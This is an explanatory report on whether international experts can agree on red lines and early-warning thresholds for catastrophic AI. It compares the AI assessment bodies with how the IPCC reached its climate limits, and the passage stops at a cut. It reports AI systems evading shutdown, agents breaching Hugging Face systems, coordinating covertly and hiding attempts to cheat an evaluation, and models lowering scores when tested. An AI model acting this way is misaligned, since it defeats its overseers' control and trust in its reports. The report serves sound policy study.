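# Scientific agreement on AI risks: can international experts set red lines and early-warning thresholds for catastrophic AI?

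## The question and the expert bodies involved

Scientific agreement on AI risks means that experts from many countries agree on which severe harms advanced AI could cause, which limits no AI system should cross, and which measurements would give early warning that a system is approaching one. Governments began to organise this work in 2023. They have since commissioned two international assessments, and several run institutes that test AI models. Scientists have also met independently to propose limits, and AI companies publish danger levels for their own products.

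The question becomes practical for a government when it learns that a new model may be near a dangerous level. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model is at that level if it can find unknown software flaws of every severity and write working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In September OpenAI described its evidence, which combined automated benchmarks (standardised tests, some public and some private) with expert assessments. OpenAI itself defined the Critical level, ran the evaluation, weighed the evidence and announced the result.

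Other developers work in much the same way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, noted in its *Preliminary Report* that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. The companies define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Whether scientists from many countries could give the minister a better answer depends on what they would have to agree on.

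### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that it can handle many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model in the autumn of 2026. AlphaFold is not a frontier model, because it only predicts the structures of proteins. It is hard to write limits for frontier models because the category changes over time. A model drops out of it when better ones appear, but keeps its dangerous abilities. Those abilities also spread to other models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

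The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A *catastrophic risk* is then the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems, such as an attack that cut off a whole country's electricity for weeks. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could recover. An outcome in which AI systems held power permanently would count as existential even if nobody had died.

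Harm on this scale could come from *misuse*, the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as when an extortion gang has a model write the program that locks a hospital's computers. It could also come from *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. A hypothetical example is an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little oversight) that copies itself to machines its developer cannot find and keeps working there. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have already violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Such experiments are evidence about whether control could fail, but they are not cases of lost control as long as the researchers can end them. The two categories can overlap, as when an attacker sends out an agent and then cannot call it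 back.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one that AISI published on 1 December 2026. With help from the American security firm SpecterOps, the institute built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and its builders planted no attack route. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials for it. AISI gave it only a goal, which was to obtain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older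 model from the same company, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions limit what a government can conclude from this result. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The simulated company had no security staff or incident response, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test may also have understated the danger, since AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering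 the model could improve the results.

The result is also hard to judge against OpenAI's definition of Critical. Two models, given only a goal, carried out a complete attack on a hardened target, which is close to OpenAI's wording, but the target was a simulation that nobody was defending. Whether that counts depends on what "hardened" means, and more test runs would not settle it.

Some evaluations are instead meant to estimate *uplift*, the factor by which access to AI raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Scale AI, a data company, and the US government's testing centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best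 was about 67% accurate. In most cases, the models answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers were interested in uplift, but scores on a question set bear on it only indirectly. Measuring it requires what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model against a baseline, such as people who have only the internet.

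### Three separate tasks

Experts who say they agree about AI risk may be referring to any of three tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the next.

Experts may name the risks by deciding which harms AI could plausibly cause and which of those would be catastrophic. They could agree that an AI-driven attack on power grids belongs on the list without having said what should be forbidden. To do that, they need a *red line*, a limit on what AI may do, be able to do or be used for that nobody is ever to cross. Two experts who accept the same evidence about the danger might still want different red lines. One might want to forbid the use of AI to attack power grids, which would leave the ability in place. Another might want to forbid any model capable of such an attack, which could also take away a tool that the grid's defenders use to find their own weak points.

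Even if they agree on a red line, someone must still decide which test result shows that a model is approaching it. Three kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. A *risk threshold* is the highest level of risk, stated as a probability and a severity of harm, that an authority judges tolerable, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a thousand people. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which developers or governments treat a model as dangerous unless stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI's Critical level is an example. An *early-warning threshold* is a lower, measurable level, set so that crossing it leaves time to act before a model reaches the red line. Success against a weakly defended simulated network could serve as an early-warning threshold for attacks on hardened networks, provided that the interval between the two gives people enough time to act.

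These tasks require different kinds of expertise. Identifying risks depends largely on evidence, which may be thin. Setting a red line also requires a judgement about which benefits people should give up for safety, and computer scientists have no special standing to make that judgement for everyone. Setting an early-warning threshold also requires a forecast of how fast models will improve, because without one nobody can estimate how much time a warning would leave to act.

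### Who does the assessing

An *assessment body* is a group of experts with a mandate to review the evidence and report what is known, disputed and unknown. AI has two international assessment bodies. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments mandated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other is a UN panel, which the General Assembly created by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, without a vote.

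The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). National institutes are government offices that do research and test models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count organisations like the UK's AISI in ten other countries.

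| Body | Founded | Members | Mandate | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023; editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | A chair, over 30 writers, and advisers whom over 30 countries and international organisations nominated | Synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI and its emerging risks; make no policy recommendations | UK government, with a secretariat at AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec |
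| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025; members in office since February 2026 | 40 experts in their personal capacity, for three years | Issue an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on non-military AI | United Nations, plus voluntary contributions |
| IDAIS | October 2023 | Scientists who attend and sign statements | None from governments; aims to build a shared understanding and inform talks between states | Safe AI Forum, a non-profit |
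| AI Security Institute (UK) | November 2023 | Government staff | Study and test advanced AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (US) | Under President Biden; renamed in 2026 | Government staff | Assess the safety of new AI models | Department of Commerce |

A government mandate gives a body an audience that asked for its findings, but it also restricts what the body may say. The UN panel may not prescribe policy, so it cannot recommend a red line. Its terms also exclude military AI, so a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would fall outside its scope. The participants in IDAIS work under no such restrictions and have used their statements to propose limits, but no government is accountable for those statements. A statement with thirty signatures shows that thirty people agree, but not how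 many of their colleagues would have refused to sign. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

In practice these bodies are less separate, because some of the same people work on several of them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and helped to convene IDAIS. Yao, Russell and Zhang are senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, as are Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who also sit on the UN panel. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

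The bodies also have some ties to governments and industry. The United Nations (2026) describes the panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution, while Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, lists the private sector and government among the fields they come from. Both descriptions can be true of people who serve in a personal capacity. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Under that cap, the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, together hold four of the 40 seats. The safety report lists China, but not the United States, among the nominators of its advisers.

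The national institutes work most closely with the models, but their access is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both developers would keep new models from the institute. AISI evidently still had some access, since its December results concern two of OpenAI's newest models. The American centre is weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

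All of these bodies are assessing AI systems that change while they write their reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months, which is three- to eightfold growth in a year. AISI's cyber tests also suggest rapid progress, though they measure something else. In April 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against a small, weakly defended network, and by December two newer models had beaten the hardest range it had built. The UN panel published its first report in July 2026, and according to its *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. If the doubling continues at the rate the panel cites, leading systems will by then complete software tasks roughly three to six times as long as they could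 in July 2026.

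## What scientific consensus means and how AI assessment bodies reach it

"Consensus" can mean at least five different things, and reports on AI risk rely on several of them. A government that is told there is a scientific consensus on a danger needs to know which kind, because each kind shows something different.

### Five meanings of consensus

*Convergence of independent evidence* occurs when separate methods lead to the same finding. It strongly supports a claim because an error in one method is unlikely to recur in another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it to argue that AI progress has sped up, citing two measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks on a single scale. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. The second, from the research organisation METR, is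 the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that.

Agreement between methods is misleading when they share a weakness. Both of these measures record performance on tests, so both would rise if developers trained their models on tasks that resemble the tests. Reports can also seem to agree independently when one is citing the other. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report when it says that governments must often decide before the evidence is clear and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Finding these claims in both reports therefore adds little independent support for them.

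*Unanimity* means that every member of a group accepts every sentence, or at least does not object strongly enough to refuse it. Because each member holds a veto, the wording tends towards what the most reluctant member will accept. A unanimous report may call an attack "possible" even when a large majority would have written "likely".

*Broad agreement* is a looser standard. Members endorse the document as a whole but not necessarily every sentence, so the group can keep claims that a doubtful member would otherwise have vetoed. Quoting a single sentence as the view of all the members can therefore mislead, because several of them may reject it.

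The *average of a survey* requires no negotiation, and respondents can answer in private, but it can hide a deep division. If half of a group puts the chance of some catastrophe near zero and the other half puts it at 20%, the average is about 10%, which nobody in the group believes. The UN panel cites a milder case from economics, where the median forecast was for American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030. Most of the disagreement around that forecast was among experts who had assumed the same pace of AI progress.

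A *signed statement* shows only that its signatories accept a short text, which they may interpret differently. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Governments could sign it while disagreeing about whether present systems already meet this condition.

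### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The writers work under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leaders. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The company reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers of the assessed models could comment on the text before publication.

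None of these reviewers can block a sentence. Bengio and colleagues say the writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". The nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. The writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, and the Chair bears ultimate responsibility. Governments therefore have less control over the text than at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve summaries line by line.

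The result is a large team's synthesis of research, which falls short of a consensus in any of the five senses. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors differ on some points, but describe them as sharing the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary. It would be a mistake to cite the report as proof that over 100 experts agree on a particular danger, because contributing to a document that describes a danger does not imply agreement about it.

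Bengio and colleagues mainly describe disagreement among researchers at large, noting, for example, that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will replace. Where the future is uncertain, they present alternatives, including four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI progress by 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence. A government can learn from this where the field is uncertain, but not whether the writers themselves disagreed about a given sentence.

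### How the UN panel reached "broad consensus"

The UN panel worked much faster. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July. In between, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. The members are "experts on mission", a UN status under which each has promised not to take instructions from any government. A small drafting staff answers to the panel on matters of content.

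The panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Ressa described a stricter agreement, telling reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and the minimum on which all the members agreed. The two descriptions are not quite consistent. If members may reject individual points, the report could include some that not all 40 accept, and readers cannot tell which.

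The panel interprets its scientific mandate under Resolution 79/325 as including a duty to document disagreement as well as consensus, so it presents conflicting studies together. For example, one study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also lists seven areas, from productivity to the misuse of biology, in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but it does not name any dissenting members.

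At the launch, Bengio defended the rule against prescribing policy. He argued that scientists can establish what is true, but that what people want is a different kind of question, and that when the two mix, "the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their role.

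The panel does not always keep to this line. It writes that AI agents are a step change "that demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. These statements favour courses of action, though none specifies a law. The panel keeps to the line most clearly on numerical thresholds and prohibitions, where it proposes none.

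### What the two reports say about catastrophe and control

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Published before December 2025 | Figures up to May 2026 |
| Control of AI systems | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas | No scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions; reliable methods of control are lacking |
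| Biological and chemical misuse | Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions; how far material barriers still hold attackers back is hard to assess | AI is lowering the expertise needed; the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-associated groups already use AI; whether attackers or defenders will gain more is uncertain | New capabilities put critical infrastructure at risk, and defenders can use them too |
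| Left out | Bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered | Military AI, including the military side of biological and chemical misuse |

Both reports treat catastrophic harm as possible. The UN panel writes that the gap between capabilities and the management of risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", while Bengio and colleagues say that some of the more uncertain risks could be severe if they materialise. Neither executive summary gives the likelihood of such harm, so a reader could accept both and still believe the chance is tiny or alarmingly high.

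The reports differ most on control, and more evidence has since emerged. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. dpa-AFX reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined. They coordinated through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents and concealed attempts to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

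The UN panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the central argument. Greater competence usually reduces failures that occur because an AI system lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake. But it can worsen *misalignment*, researchers' term for a capable system pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user intended, because the system becomes better at reaching the wrong goal. The panel classed the Hugging Face incident as misalignment because the agents pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned. It also found that several protections had failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring.

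Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI's agents do not meet this definition because people stopped them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term more widely, to any case in which people cannot count on being able to steer, restrict or halt a system that acts on its own. People may stop a system once without being able to do so reliably, and the panel found that halting this incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably keep agents under control today. Two bodies that share a chair could therefore describe the same event differently while agreeing on the facts.

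Neither body sets or recommends a threshold, and both reports describe thresholds as a practice of developers. The strongest call for an international mechanism came from states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted an appeal to member states to explore an institution that could convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed". The dpa-AFX article does not mention a level at which that would happen.

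### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement among experts about what to study in AI safety. The first edition, which began at a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025, sorted research into three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

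Such a group can agree on what research is needed more easily than on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are unlikely and someone who expects them soon can both want better uplift studies, each expecting the results to support their view. Casper and Mindermann add that agreeing on research priorities benefits every party and puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. But a limit on what companies may build would require some of the contributors' employers to give something up.

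The document's priorities for biological and chemical security include uplift studies and "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". The experts thus agreed that such thresholds are worth having but still need to be worked out through research. They also describe AI behaviour that undermines control, such as understating abilities during a test, as an early warning of loss of control, but they do not say how much of this behaviour should trigger action.

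### Does "science cannot guarantee safety" describe a risk?

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that when the UN panel published its report, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. The panel itself made the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Such violations are often harmless, so the panel's claim is not equivalent to Bengio's claim about catastrophic harm.

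Strictly speaking, science can't guarantee anything, so the statement is informative only if "guarantee" means, as it might to an engineer, good evidence that failures are rarer than a stated rate. Suppose a model violates its instructions with probability *p* in each independent trial. If testers run *n* trials and see no violation, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, because the chance of *n* clean trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% at roughly that value. Three hundred clean trials would support an upper limit of 1% on *p*, while a limit of one in a million would take about three million.

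This calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models may recognise when they are being tested and could lower their scores on dangerous tasks, whether or not they are instructed to. If a model does that, even three million clean trials would not establish the limit. So the guarantee is missing both because the available methods are flawed and because there are too few tests.

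Read this way, Bengio's sentence expresses agreement about what scientists do not know. A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at one in five could both accept it, and it gives no probability to compare with a risk threshold. The panel's sentence goes further, because observed violations are positive evidence of a hazard. Establishing a risk of catastrophe also requires showing that an agent has the capability to do severe harm and an environment that permits it. Bengio argues that a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment were all present in the Hugging Face incident. The brief does not predict severe loss of control, but the panel refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

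If scientists agree that nobody knows whether an AI model is safe, that agreement can still decide whether it is released, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Regulators of medicines generally require a company to show that a drug is safe enough before they allow its sale. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that couldn't show its model was safe enough would have to keep it off the market. If companies may release a product until someone proves it dangerous, the same uncertainty would not stop the release. Scientists can report what is unknown, but choosing between these rules is a political decision.

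### Objections to the procedures

Critics can object first to the choice of members. The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and include economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. They are not a random sample of AI researchers, so their agreement cannot show what share of the field holds a view. The United States and China have four seats between them, although institutions in those countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. But nationality is a poor guide to expertise, and an assessment body needs members who can judge the evidence more than it needs a representative sample. Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, argued that the mix of countries strengthens the result, because scientists from every region "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place". She was describing her own panel, but if she is right, national loyalty does not explain the agreement.

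Bengio's influence is harder to dismiss. He leads the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, was Bengio's scientific adviser on the safety report, and Stephen Casper wrote for both documents. The bodies can reply that the UN panel elected its co-chairs and that the safety report's writers decided on its content jointly. The UN panel's sentence about guarantees is also more limited than the one Bengio gave to the press, which suggests that the members did not simply adopt his view. But a news reader who saw only his remark would have taken the stronger version for the panel's finding.

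Groups that seek agreement may also leave out whatever remains unsettled. Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings require the most evidence and negotiation. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk, because the worst outcomes also have the least direct evidence. The same caution excludes some reassuring claims, such as a firm prediction that AI progress will soon stall. Both bodies reduce the loss by listing evidence gaps, although governments give a listed gap less weight than a finding. The safety report goes further by concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is thinnest.

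Time pressure can also push members towards agreement. The UN panel had to publish before a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its members had never worked together before. Anyone who doubted a paragraph had little time to argue against it. The rule that members need not endorse every point partly solves this, because they can disagree without delaying the report, but it also hides their disagreement from readers. Named dissents, or a vote count on the most disputed findings, would show governments how firm the agreement is.

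An AFP reporter raised a further objection at the launch. She said the IPCC had spent its early decades explaining the science "and it didn't work", so a panel barred from making recommendations could fail in the same way. Bengio answered that the UN had created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states can seek agreement on policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign as individuals. This arrangement keeps the panel neutral, but the success of its work depends on governments.

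### Which governments support these bodies

The International AI Safety Report lists 29 countries among those that nominated its advisers. They include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Ukraine and most of the larger Western economies, but not Russia or the United States. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. A nomination is a limited form of support, since it does not commit a government to any of the findings.

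The resolution that created the UN panel passed without a vote, so no state insisted on one, but some states may not have supported it. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, have given the panel money or other help. The panel does not thank the United States or China for a contribution. Its American and Chinese members serve in a personal capacity, so their membership is not evidence of either government's view of the panel.

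The 2026 Singapore Consensus also lists no contributors from the American government, though American companies and universities are well represented. Its contributors include people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office, an Indian ministry and a Chinese state research academy. These absences matter because American institutions produced 59 of the notable models of 2025, more than those of all other countries combined. The absences do not prove that Washington opposes the work.

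## How climate science and politics arrived at the 1.5 and 2 °C limits

The IPCC, whose summaries Bengio cited as an example of political wrangling over science, has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Governments have since agreed on two limits to global warming, first 2 °C and later 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, but the IPCC recommended neither. Scientists described the effects of warming at each temperature, and politicians decided how much warming they would tolerate, though for years each group attributed the choice of number to the other.

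### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are governments, but scientists write its reports, assessing published research rather than doing new research. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the elected leaders of a working group choose the authors. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second for at least eight more. Authors must describe competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* puts the scale of this work at 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

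Governments *approve* a report's Summary for Policymakers, which means delegates go through it line by line, with the authors present, until they agree. They only *accept* the long underlying chapters, which means they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. The IPCC (2024) argues that the authors' presence keeps changes to the summary consistent with the chapters. However, authors may also alter accepted chapters to match the approved summary.

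Delegates used this power in September 2013, when they argued over the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea reached the IPCC, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and delegates reportedly approved that part last. The scientists who wrote the chapter had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared support for each sentence. The carbon budget stayed in the summary. Ten years later, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on another summary, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message.

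In return, governments become committed to the result. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) describe this as ownership of the content. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it hard to call it alarmist later. But when the summary omits a claim, readers cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or a delegation objected.

### Words with numbers attached

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales that IPCC authors use to express uncertainty. One of them, *likelihood*, expresses the probability of an outcome, and each term on the scale stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

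| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Confidence* describes how well the research supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who has never seen the coin might guess 50% with very low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings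 without a confidence level or a probability.

In the IPCC's 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*. The 2010 guidance removed those numbers and warned against reading confidence as a probability.

Groups of experts tend to converge on a view that someone has voiced and then become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Authors may also neglect improbable disasters, so the guidance encourages them to describe the extremes of the range, in words if they have no numbers.

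### From a first approximation to a treaty

The economist William Nordhaus suggested a 2 °C limit in the 1970s. As Oppenheimer and Petsonk explain in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, he proposed keeping the climate within its normal long-term range, and 2 °C of warming would bring temperatures to roughly what researchers then thought was their highest sustained level in the past ten thousand years or so. He called his proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not sure he had even the direction of the desired change right.

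Scientists made a more considered attempt in 1990. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a forerunner of the IPCC, had first proposed a maximum rate of warming, 0.1 °C per decade, because forests and coastlines cope better with slow change. It then added a limit on total warming of 1 or 2 °C. *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990) reports that participants at a workshop in Rotterdam reached a consensus on the recommended targets and wanted governments to review them periodically. The report warned that warming beyond 1 °C might set off "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" (Carbon Brief, *Two degrees*, 2014), and it did not present 2 °C as safe.

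Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, food production to remain secure and economies to develop sustainably. Oppenheimer and Petsonk say Austria's delegates played an important part in this. The delegates had noticed that the ozone treaties lacked a measurable long-term objective and did not want to repeat the omission. The negotiators still left the concentration and the date to be decided later.

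European environment ministers declared in 1996 that warming should not exceed 2 °C. According to Carbon Brief, support for the limit then grew slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets but did not mention the limit, and American diplomats reportedly removed it from a draft G8 statement in 2008. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognised the case for limiting warming but contained no commitments to achieve it. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C limit in Cancún in 2010.

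### What the IPCC contributed

The IPCC declined to define "dangerous" because it considered the question outside its mandate. Instead, in 2001 it published a diagram of five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large-scale events such as the loss of an ice sheet. Each has a vertical bar that turns from white through yellow to red as global temperature rises, so the diagram became known as "burning embers". The IPCC placed the colours by judging the literature as a whole, and blurred the boundaries where it was unsure.

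The scientists who drew the diagram tried to keep choices about acceptable risk out of it. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they left out green so that nobody would read part of a bar as safe. For the 2007 report, another team drew up seven criteria for selecting the most serious dangers, including magnitude, timing and reversibility. It applied six and left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. A bar can thus show the temperature at which coral reefs face high risk, but governments must decide how much they would pay to save them.

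Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) compiled all the embers in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They found that, excluding cases with high adaptation, half of the assessed risks rise from moderate to high between 1.5 °C and roughly 2 to 2.3 °C. This gives some support to the limits, but most of those embers date from after 2018, so they cannot explain why ministers chose 2 °C in 1996.

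Scientists and negotiators reviewed the limit together in the Structured Expert Dialogue of 2013 to 2015. Its report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C is safe. It recommended treating 2 °C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and said less warming would be preferable. More than a hundred countries already supported 1.5 °C. In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

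Governments asked the IPCC what 1.5 °C would involve after they had already chosen it as a limit. The IPCC's 2018 report projected with high confidence that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C, and with very high confidence that more than 99% would be lost at 2 °C. It also found that to stay at 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

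### Was 2 °C ever a scientific result?

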